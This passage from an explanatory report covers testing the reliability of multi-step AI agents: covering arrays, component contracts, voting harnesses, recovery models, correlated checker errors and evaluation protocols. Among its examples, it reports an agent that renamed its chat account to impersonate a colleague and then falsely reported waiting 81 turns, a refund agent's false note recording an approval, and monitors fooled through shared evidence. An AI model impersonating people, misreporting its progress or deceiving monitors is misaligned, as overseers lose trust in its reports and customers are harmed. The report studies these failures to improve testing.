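If the effects interact but no fault depends on more than t factors, testers can detect every fault with a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. The four coin-toss results from an earlier section, 000, 011, 101 and 110, form a covering array for every pair among three yes-or-no factors. If all four tests pass, no single factor or pair causes a fault. The tests would still miss a fault that needs all three factors to be 1. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) states the general guarantee that if every test passes, any remaining fault must involve more than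 t factors.

Ten factors with three values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 405 in all. Each test covers 45 of these, so nine tests would be enough if none were repeated. Some repetition is unavoidable, however, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 as the known minimum number of tests. Those 14 tests can reveal any fault that testing all 59,049 possible combinations would reveal, provided that no fault needs three or more conditions to occur together.

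The guarantee also requires a fault to show up every time its conditions are present, but a language model may fail only occasionally. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that some pair causes 1% of the time, the shop would have to run each of the 14 tests about 300 times, or about 4,200 runs in total.

The best evidence on how many conditions must combine to trigger real faults comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none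 needed more than six.

Testing every pair of factors is often not enough. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, pairwise tests caught over 80% of the bugs in two categories but only about half of those in the engine and the interface. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that pairwise tests caught 50% to 97% of bugs across studies. In its guide *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, the US standards institute NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but acknowledges that this cannot guarantee finding every defect. With 20 inputs of ten values each, covering every combination of values for any four inputs might take 20,000 tests, far fewer than the 10²⁰ possible combinations of all 20.

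These studies include only failures that someone noticed and explained. A fault that needs ten conditions is rare and hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to appear in the records. Of the 342 medical recalls, 233 gave too little detail to count the conditions. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the available data "certainly not conclusive".

### Do language models have factors?

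Covering arrays should work reasonably well for the factors that are easy to list, such as the model version, the customer's language and the tools the agent can use. But the text in the agent's context can vary without limit, and no tester would think to list "an earlier note wrongly records an approval" as a factor. Testers of conventional software handle large ranges of input by dividing them into classes and assuming that the software treats all members of a class alike. This assumption is much riskier for a language model, which may respond differently to two wordings of the same request.

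Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also warn that the approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. An agent's run is a sequence of events, and two conditions may have different effects depending on their order.

Even for factors that testers can list, setting a value doesn't ensure that it has any effect during the test. Zhang and colleagues, who found the harness failures that needed three changes, note that two stored changes can coexist without the agent using both in the same run. If one change is a memory that the agent never retrieves, the pair is counted as covered even though the run never tested the two changes together.

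One experiment shows how well pairwise arrays work on AI models when the factors are known. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models questions about photographs and altered the photograph, the question or both. They used five kinds of change for each, such as blurring the image or adding keyboard errors to the text, each at four strengths. This gave 20 altered versions of the image, 20 of the question and 400 combinations.

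For two Qwen models, 29% and 26% of the questions that passed all 40 single changes failed with at least one combination. Each question was tested with 400 combinations, and fewer than 0.6% of these combined tests failed. Most of the failures were real, though. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable tests that had passed failed on the rerun. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to frontier models.

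Wan and Wang described each combination by the kind and strength of its image change and the kind and strength of its text change. A pairwise array over these four factors needs 25 tests. Such arrays found only 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models. When the 25 tests covered the strongest changes first, they found 65% and 68%. Starting with combinations that had often caused failures in other models found about 80%.

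The arrays covered every pair of values, but many failures depended on a particular setting of all four factors. One model correctly answered "Black" when the image had the weakest blur, and also when the question had mild errors of the kind text-recognition software makes, but it answered "Brown" when both were present. You could also describe this fault as needing only two conditions, a particular image and a particular wording, but then each factor has 20 values and a pairwise array needs all 400 combinations. The number of conditions a fault needs therefore depends on how the tester divides the input into factors, so a limit of six conditions from conventional software has no clear meaning for a prompt.

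### Contracts between components

Engineers can sometimes avoid listing combinations by giving each component a contract. An assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G about its own behavior. The component satisfies the contract if every possible behavior lies in

G ∪ (not A)

so that either the guarantee holds or the assumption has failed. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give an example close to the refund agent. If a policy service supplies valid authorization information, the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. An agent that overpays because the service supplied the wrong limit has not broken its contract.

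Two contracts can be combined when the first guarantees everything the second assumes. If component 1 guarantees B whenever A holds, and component 2 guarantees C whenever B holds, then together they guarantee C whenever A holds. Separate teams can therefore check the two components without testing them together.

The rule fails when the assumptions form a circle. Suppose an intake agent learns what counts as a valid claim from a reviewer's approvals, and the reviewer trusts whatever the intake agent forwards. The intake agent's contract is to forward only valid claims if the approvals are valid, and the reviewer's is to approve only valid claims if the forwarded ones are valid. Both contracts hold even if both agents are wrong about every claim, because each contract's assumption is then false.

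Two agents' guarantees can safely depend on each other if each guarantee depends only on what happened earlier. If all approvals so far were valid, the next forwarded claim is valid, and so is the next approval. So if the initial approvals are valid, neither agent can be the first to break its guarantee. This argument works for guarantees that something bad will never happen, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen, since two agents that each promise to reply after the other may wait forever.

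The refund agent's notes have the same structure. The agent's contract might be that if every earlier note is true, the next one will be too. The false note at request 7 broke that contract.

A language model can meet its guarantees only with some probability. Suppose the first component breaks its guarantee at most 1% of the time, and the second breaks its own at most 1% of the time for each input that satisfies B. By the union bound, the whole system then fails at most 2% of the time. An average failure rate of 1% on a tester's own inputs would not establish the second component's bound, because that component might always fail on 1% of permitted inputs. If the first component produces only those inputs, the system always fails.

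For ordinary code, software can check contracts. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system that treats each function's contract as an assume-guarantee obligation. AI agents direct the work, and a solver checks it within set bounds. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a programming language for agents and a machine-checked proof that it guarantees noninterference, the confidentiality property from the previous section. Every agent written in the language inherits this guarantee, though it doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. The proof is about where information can flow and doesn't show that the agent's decisions are correct.

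### A guarantee designed to add up

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a rare example of a safety property whose definition makes losses add up. A random procedure M for publishing information about a dataset is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

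When ε is small, nobody can learn much from the result about whether a given record was in the data. At ε = 0.1, including the record makes any result at most about 11% more likely.

If an organization publishes two results, each with fresh random noise, and their privacy losses are at most ε₁ and ε₂, the total loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. The probability of seeing both results is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Changing one person's record multiplies these two probabilities by at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it multiplies their product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The argument still works if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. Ten results with a loss of at most 0.1 each therefore have a total loss of at most 1.

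Simpler privacy rules do not combine this way. Suppose a rule requires every patient in a published table to share an age group and postcode with several others, and two hospitals each publish a table that satisfies it. If a neighbor knows that a woman visited both hospitals for the same illness, and the entries for her group in the two tables have only one diagnosis in common, the neighbor learns her diagnosis.

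The sum protects people only if it counts every release, including those by other organizations. The basic definition protects only a single record, so the bound is fifty times weaker for a customer with fifty records.

Money adds up in the same way. If payment software limits each of fifty requests to $200, the agent can pay out at most $10,000, whatever it decides and however its errors depend on each other. The $9,500 it paid one customer was within that bound. If the shop wants a bound of $1,000, it can limit each request to $20 or cap the total across requests. But there is no comparable unit for adding up harms such as misleading customers.

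### What a language model's contract would need

In a contract for the refund agent's judgment of whether an exception applies, the assumption would have to specify where the facts come from. The delivery date, for example, must come from the shop's database, not the customer's message. The guarantee could require the answer to name an exception in the policy and cite a record that supports it. Ordinary code can check all of this, but it can't check whether the judgment is right. For that, the contract needs a maximum error rate and a description of the requests that rate covers. The contract should also specify what happens when an assumption fails, such as handing the case to a member of staff.

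The contract's strength depends on how the program enforces it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rules that are only stated in the prompt, rules that code checks, and rules that the model cannot break because it lacks the means. The shop could write the $200 limit in the prompt, have the payment software reject larger amounts, or give the agent no access to payments above $200.

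Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. AI agents inferred what each call's contract should contain from a description of the call's purpose, and other agents extracted the rules the code implemented. People reviewed every step. 82% of the places had checks both before and after the call, but 63% of the expected rules were missing or too weak, and only 5.3% of the places satisfied their whole contract. One system, Codewhale, ran a model's reply as a program if the reply contained a certain kind of code block. It checked that the code was there, but not whether anyone had approved running it.

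The 63% depends on how demanding the expected contracts were, and other reviewers might have asked for less. But Weng and colleagues also tried to exploit some of the gaps by hand. Of 60 ways a missing rule might lead to harm, 38 worked on the running systems, and enforcing the missing rule in code stopped all 38.

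## Can checking and correction during a run make single-step evidence enough?

A harness can make up for a fairly high error rate at each step by asking more than once. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task without an error about 0.004% of the time. Now suppose the harness asks the model three times at every step and follows the majority. If a single attempt is wrong with probability p, and wrong attempts always agree with each other, then

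P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

because either exactly two attempts are wrong or all three are. At p = 1% this is about 0.03%, and the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps rises to about 74%.

Voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model gets a step wrong 60% of the time, a vote among three attempts is wrong 65% of the time. With 101 attempts, the vote is wrong about 98% of the time.

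An average error rate therefore doesn't determine how much voting will help. If 1% of steps are always wrong and the rest are always right, the average is still 1%, and voting changes nothing. If one step in 75 is wrong three quarters of the time and the others are never wrong, voting raises the average error rate from 1% to about 1.1%. An isolated test that reports only the average can't distinguish these cases from the one where voting works.

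### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models of the time became unreliable beyond five or six disks when they tried to write out the whole solution themselves.

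Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move and the current position. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passed to the next call. The harness kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a rule that requires a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

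1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can handle such long tasks.

The harness also threw away any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and often the model had started to repeat itself.

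The system made every move correctly. It needed at least three responses per move, or more than three million in all, and the few moves that needed extra votes added almost nothing to that total. Dividing the task into single moves helps keep the number of votes low. If each call had to produce hundreds of moves, few attempts would be entirely right and two would rarely match.

The prompt gave the model a complete procedure for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to follow it: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that uses a different disk. A short conventional program could also follow this procedure. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and present the experiment as a test of execution, not planning. They also report a preliminary test on multiplication in which the agents voted on how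 to divide up the problem. With enough votes, the agents solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones.

This is an unusually favorable case for relying on isolated tests. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate from a random sample of steps with correct inputs and used it to set the required lead at three votes. Each call receives only the previous move and the current position, so until an error gets through, every step of the run looks just like a step of the test. The prediction from single steps held for the full run.

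The run could still have failed without warning. The check for repeated errors sampled 10,000 steps, so it had only a 1% chance of including any particular one. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes because the model often mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. It also wrote the resulting position differently from one wrong answer to the next, which split the wrong votes. If the model had usually given the same wrong answer there, the run would have failed at that step, and the earlier calibration would probably have shown nothing unusual.

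### One step that is usually wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle where this does happen. In Checkers Jumping, n red checkers and n blue ones face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the two sides must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 195 for n = 13. Again, the prompt supplied the strategy, each call proposed one move, and the harness accepted a move once it led by three votes.

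The models made almost no errors on most steps, but they got a few steps wrong more than half the time. On those steps, they usually chose the right move and then copied the board incorrectly. For example, o4-mini tended to drop one checker from a long row of identical red ones. More votes would not help there, because the model's most common answer was wrong.

LEAD, short for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, gives such steps a second kind of attempt:

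1. The harness asks for the next step n times. If all the answers agree, it accepts them.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to write out the next eight steps, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before.
3. It discards any attempt that contradicts a step it has already accepted.
4. It takes each remaining attempt's answer to the disputed step as a vote and continues until one answer leads by three.

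The starting point matters because a step can be hard when the model starts there and easy when it arrives from an earlier step. On the hardest step of one puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that step. When it started one step earlier, it was right 74% of the time on each of the two steps, so it apparently got the hard step right whenever it had got the easier one right. The harness discards attempts that get the earlier step wrong, so most of the remaining attempts are correct.

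The table gives the share of runs that solved the whole puzzle.

| Model and puzzle size | Moves | One attempt per step | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
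| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the puzzle with 288 moves but never solved the one with 255. Length is a poor predictor of success here, and a developer who had tested only the even sizes would have badly misjudged the odd ones.

Votes from more than one starting point contributed most. Without them, o4-mini's success at n = 13 fell from 76% to zero. But on one puzzle, Qwen3-235B did better with ordinary voting (100%) than with LEAD (84%). LEAD also uses more tokens, about 7 million per solution for o4-mini at n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

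The harness also still depends on some disagreement, because it looks ahead only if the first answers differ. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, the first 17 answers were so often identical and wrong that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 instead, which raised token use to about 44 million. If a model gave the same wrong answer every time, no number of draws would trigger the lookahead.

The same limit applies to safety. If a model usually takes a harmful action in some situation, a majority of its copies will vote for that action. Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps make agents safer because each call has little information and can affect little. That is plausible for harm attempted in a single call, but not for harm that shows only across many calls, such as the fifty refunds to one customer.

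### Clean, contaminated and failed

Voting tries to stop an error before it enters the run. An agent can also find and repair errors afterwards, and Wang and colleagues, who traced the origins of errors in 95 failed runs, use a simple model to show how much this could help. At any step, a run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. It moves between these states with fixed probabilities:

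| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At each step, q is the chance that an error enters a run that has none. Once an error is present, r is the chance per step that the agent detects and repairs it, and b is the chance per step that it makes the run fail. With q = 3%, b = 5% and no recovery, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps, and more than half of the survivors still contain an error. If r is 25%, about 64% survive, and most of these are free of errors.

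The reason is that each contamination ends in either repair or failure, and it ends in failure with probability b/(b + r). Without recovery, that probability is 1. With r = 25% it is 5/30, or one in six. When errors are rare, the long-run chance of failure per step is therefore roughly

q × b / (b + r)

which falls from about 3% to 0.5%. To get the same 64% survival without recovery, the agent would have to lower its error rate from 3% to less than 0.6%.

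Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on recovery. That holds for the comparison they make, but halving the error rate q also halves the long-run risk, whatever the recovery rate r is. Improving recovery matters most when r starts near zero. A test that scores each step from a clean start measures something like q but provides no information about r, because it never gives the agent an error to repair.

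The values in the example are invented, and a repair rate of 25% per step may be hard to reach. In 29 of the 95 failed runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem. In 34 runs there was some response, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate r.

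The assumption of a constant r is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents noticed 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. A refund agent would probably notice a crashed order database more often than a wrong delivery date.

Going back to an earlier saved state doesn't solve this either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to the point just before its error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or a stopping rule was at fault, and the restored agent would have followed it again.

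### Actions that recovery cannot undo

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't take back an email it has sent or a false statement that people have already acted on. A payment falls in between, because the shop can ask for the money back but the customer may have spent it. Deleting a file is reversible only if someone kept a copy.

In the three-state model, such an action takes a run straight from clean to failed. If this happens with probability d at each step, at most (1 − d)ᴺ of runs survive N steps, however good the agent is at repairing other errors. If d is 1 in 1,000, at most about 90% of runs survive 100 steps and about 37% survive 1,000.

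Attempts at recovery can do harm. Suppose the agent issues a refund and the confirmation gets lost. If it assumes the payment failed and tries again, the customer gets paid twice. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Payment services can prevent this by attaching a unique key to each request and ignoring repeats. In another benchmark, such keys lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. But an agent may word its second request differently, and if the key depends on the wording, the service will treat the retry as new.

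The check on an irreversible action therefore has to come before the action, like the pre-execution check that made agents with skills safer. Voting can serve as this check if the copies vote on a proposed payment and the harness then makes the payment only once. The harness can also queue outgoing messages and payments and check them together before sending them, which could reveal fifty payments to one customer.

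### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A checker is useful only if it catches the errors that the agent actually makes, and two copies of one model often fail together. Using a different company's model as the checker helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

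Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since models that gave the same correct answer would be marked as sharing an error. This would affect the best models most.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models by comparing their answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they approved errors they shared, and underrated more accurate models because they marked down answers better than their own. A developer who uses a weaker model to check a strong agent faces both problems.

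A newer measurement shows even more agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one. Some of the shortfall arises because a majority vote counts weak models as much as strong ones.

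The hard steps in Checkers Jumping, by contrast, differed a lot from model to model. Slips in copying a row of checkers may differ between models, whereas a legal question can lead all of them to the same wrong answer. Different models may therefore be good at catching each other's slips but bad at catching misconceptions they share, so a developer would have to measure how much their errors overlap on the actual task.

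Giving checkers independent evidence can matter more than using independent models. If three checkers all read the agent's false note that a supervisor approved an exception, they will probably all approve the refund. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

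### What a grade for each step verifies

Another kind of check, called process supervision when used in training, grades each step of an agent's reasoning instead of only the final answer. It can locate the first faulty step in a long solution and catch a right answer that rests on two errors that cancel out.

Each grade measures whether a step is correct, given what came before. In a proof, that is nearly enough, because if the premises are true and every step follows, the conclusion is true. But the grades don't measure whether the premises are true or whether the proof establishes the theorem someone asked for.

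Suppose a customer asks the shop to repair a kettle under warranty, and the agent's note records this as a refund request on day 34. The agent reasons that 34 is more than 30, that the note lists no exception, and that the shop should decline. A grader who starts from the note can approve every later step, although the customer never asked for a refund.

Wang and colleagues found real cases of this. In 10 of their 95 runs, the error began when a manager agent passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the agents doing the work never saw the original question. They also found 44 runs in which a verifier approved something it should have rejected. In six of these, the error began with a garbled or substituted task, and checking the solution more carefully against that task would not have helped.

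In another run, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A grader that assumed the message had reached Alex could reasonably approve each decision to wait. To find the problem, it would have to question that assumption, which every one of those decisions depended on.

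Grading steps also misses whatever the agent leaves out. If the agent never checks whether a product is under recall, the grader has no faulty step to mark. The grader needs the original request and a list of what the finished job must satisfy, written before the agent starts and kept outside its control. Wang and colleagues judged that setting the task and its limits at the outset would have addressed the error in 64 of the 95 runs, and that an independent judge who read the evidence the agents had ignored would have addressed it in 70. They based these counts on transcripts and did not rerun the agents with either safeguard.

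## How can an evaluation be built to speak for combinations?

A developer can measure how often an agent completes a whole job by running the job many times. That success rate is the right number for deciding whether to deploy, but it doesn't explain the failures. An agent that completes 10% of its runs may be bad at one stage, or it may be good at each stage separately but bad at working from its own earlier output.

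To find out whether combining steps lowers performance, a tester needs to compare results on a whole job with results on the stages of that same job. Scores on unrelated short and long tasks don't settle the question. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.2% on single-step text tasks and 65.0% on multi-step text tasks with tools, but the tasks are different, so harder steps could explain the whole difference.

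Peng and colleagues propose a protocol for this. A shortened version, with a step added at the start, is:

1. List the combinations that deployment will produce, and define success and safety violations for the whole job.
2. Divide the job into stages, each with a condition that someone can check, and prepare a checkpoint for each stage.
3. Test every stage from its checkpoint with the model, tools and harness that deployment will use.
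4. Predict the success rate of the whole job, and record the prediction before running it.
5. Run the whole job many times and compare.
6. If there is a gap, change the history, the state or the budget, one at a time, and measure again.

The refund shop could start with its last thousand support sessions and record how long they were, how often one customer wrote twice, and how often an exception came up late. It can put the factors it is able to list, such as language and product type, into a covering array. It also has to write down requirements that apply only to the whole session, such as a limit on the total paid to one customer, because no test of a single stage will include them.

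The pass condition for each stage should include what the next stage needs. *Learning to Compose* (2026), a study of simulated robots, treats finishing one task and leaving things ready for the next as separate events. In one run, the robot handled a mug correctly and the mug stayed in place, but the software then couldn't find the pudding needed for the next task.

The graders need testing too. Wan and colleagues ran three checks on every grader in APIFlow-Bench: an agent that did nothing had to fail, the reference solution had to pass, and a solution with corrupted evidence had to fail. A reviewer who then looked for flaws in the finished grader still found six errors, which they fixed. In OmniStepBench, a second AI judge reviewed suspicious scores and removed 143 that the evidence from the run did not support. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a judge disagreed with 1.4% of verdicts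 from purpose-written tests but 32.4% of verdicts from tests taken from old code changes. Errors that common could create or hide a gap by themselves.

### What the checkpoints leave out

The product baseline multiplies, for each stage, the agent's chance of passing it after passing all the earlier ones. If the checkpoints copied real runs in every respect, the product would equal the success rate of full runs by the chain rule of probability, and the horizon residual would be zero apart from sampling error. The residual therefore measures the effect of whatever the checkpoints clean up or add, and these choices determine what that is:

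| Choice | Cleaner checkpoint | More realistic checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Correct files and records prepared by the tester | Files and records that the agent produced itself |
| History | An empty transcript | The transcript of the run so far |
| Goal | The tester states the goal of this stage | The agent knows only the goal of the whole job |
| Budget | A fresh allowance for each stage | What an ordinary run would have left |

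If the tester runs request 31 of the refund session from a clean state, which contains only true notes, any harm from the false note at request 7 appears as a gap between the prediction and the result. If the tester uses the agent's own notes, the harm lowers the score for request 31, which makes the prediction more accurate but the harm harder to see.

Stating a stage's goal in a test makes the most difference for steps the agent might forget. The prompt "Check whether this product is under recall" tests whether the agent can check, but in deployment nobody will remind it to. Peng and colleagues recommend testing a stage both with and without its goal stated.

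The stages must also fit together. Suppose the agent stores a customer's address in one field, while the tester's reference solution uses four. Both are valid, but a checkpoint built from the reference doesn't continue the agent's work. The tester can limit scoring to runs that follow the reference path, build later checkpoints from the agent's own solutions, or simulate the different paths. Simulation is also better than multiplying the stages' success rates when the agent can retry a stage or recover from an error.

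### A hundred renames and a four-stage migration

A job can be long because it has many parts or because its parts build on each other. Peng and colleagues use "work exposure" for the number of required stages that can be checked separately. "Dependency depth" is the number of stages in the longest chain in which each stage needs the one before.

Renaming a hundred unrelated variables has a work exposure of 100 and a depth of 1. A database migration may have only four stages, which change the schema (the definition of what the database holds), then the code that stores the data, then the API, and then the client program that people use. Its work exposure and depth are both 4. The number of turns measures neither, since a single command can change hundreds of files and searching for one bug can take many turns.

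If the agent gets each of 100 renames right 99% of the time and each of four migration stages right 80% of the time, multiplying those rates gives a product baseline of about 37% for the renames and 41% for the migration. The migration is more likely to fall below its baseline, because an error in the schema can break everything built on it, whereas a bad rename doesn't directly break the other 99. The renames can still affect each other through the transcript, which grows with every edit.

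A tester can measure the effect of depth by comparing the migration with four unrelated edits that the agent gets right as often as the migration's stages when each is tested separately. Both jobs then have the same baseline. If only the migration falls short of it, dependence between the stages is the likely reason.

### How many runs the comparison needs

Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the sampling variance of the residual. If stage i has success rate qᵢ in mᵢ trials, and the whole job has success rate P in m₀ full runs, then

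variance ≈ Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P)/(m₀P)

In the earlier example, the coding agent succeeds at each of four stages 80% of the time and at the full task 10% of the time, with 100 trials of each. Each stage adds 0.2/80 = 0.0025 to the variance of the residual, or 0.01 for all four, and the full runs add 0.9/10 = 0.09. The total variance is 0.10, so the standard error is about 0.32 and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.6. The residual is therefore 1.41 ± 0.6 nats, so the agent succeeds somewhere between two and eight times less often than predicted.

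Nine tenths of that variance comes from the full runs. If a full run takes as many resources as four stage trials, cutting the stage trials from 100 to 50 frees enough for 50 more full runs and lowers the margin slightly, from 0.62 to 0.55.

A smaller gap could easily go undetected. If the agent completed 30% of its runs instead of the predicted 41%, the residual would be 0.31 with a margin of 0.36, so the shortfall could be due to chance. The formula also assumes independent trials, but trials that share tasks or checkpoints tend to succeed or fail together, which usually makes the true margin wider. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the margin by resampling whole tasks.

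The comparison is of little use when the predicted success rate is close to zero. If each of twenty stages succeeds 80% of the time, the predicted rate for the full job is 1.2%. An agent that matches this rate has a 31% chance of failing all of 100 full runs, so a complete failure is only weak evidence of a gap. A single success would put the observed rate at 1%, with a margin of error of about 2 nats, or a factor of seven in either direction. The tester should choose a shorter job or easier stages, and record how far each run got.

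The residual can make a large increase in rare safety failures look negligible. If an agent breaks a safety rule on 0.1% of requests in separate tests, we would expect 4.9% of fifty-request sessions to contain a violation. If 15% do, the rate is three times the prediction, but the residual, calculated from the share of sessions without a violation, is only 0.11. For safety, it is better to compare the predicted and observed failure rates directly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting both where violations occur and how many runs contain any, because averages over steps can hide rare catastrophic runs.

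### Finding the cause of a gap

When an intervention such as clearing the transcript changes the full runs, the checkpoints must include the same intervention. Comparing the new runs with the old prediction shows only whether the intervention helped.

Observing which runs fail doesn't show what caused the failures. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software tasks in which none of the 71 runs that compressed their history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused the failures, or runs that were already going badly may have become long enough to need it.

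Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) carried out much of the procedure in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. The job was to analyze videos of fruit flies whose neurons researchers control with light, and to test whether controlling the neurons changed how the flies walked. The team divided the job into seven stages and tested four agents on each stage three times. Two of the agents then attempted the whole job, in six runs with instructions for every stage and six with only the final goal. All twelve runs failed at the final statistical comparison, which the better agents had reliably passed in isolation.

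To find out why, Horstmann and colleagues replaced inputs in the six runs that had full instructions. The final stage still failed every time when they supplied correct positions for the flies' bodies. When they gave it correct inputs from all the earlier stages, it passed in two of three runs for Claude Code and one of three for Codex. Faulty inputs were therefore a large part of the problem, and they didn't come only from body tracking.

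Some earlier stages also got worse without any bad input. In those six runs, nearly half of the agents' models for locating body parts and recognizing walking did not follow the required interface, so nobody could score them. The same agents made no such errors when given one stage at a time. They also built simpler solutions in the full runs, for example by training for less time. The study has too few runs to estimate the residual precisely, but replacing the inputs made it possible to distinguish inherited errors from lower effort, which a success rate of zero could not show.

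### Passing the same task every time

Some benchmarks report pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. *τ-bench* introduced it in 2024 for work like customer service, where consistency matters. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

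C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four successes in five attempts, there are ten pairs of attempts and six contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. Every attempt at a task uses the same customer instructions and starting database, and only the wording generated by the agent and the simulated customer varies, so pass^8 measures how reliably the agent handles the same request repeatedly.

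If you draw eight tasks at random and give the agent a fresh start on each, the chance that it gets all eight right is 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The 25% is higher because it comes mostly from easy tasks that the agent passes nearly every time, whereas eight random tasks will usually include a hard one. Neither figure covers eight customers in one session, where the agent's notes carry over from one customer to the next.

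*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes using such discrepancies as a warning that repeated runs share conditions, such as task difficulty. Repeating a task is worthwhile anyway, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that researchers too often base an agent's score on a single run.

### Three designs and their costs

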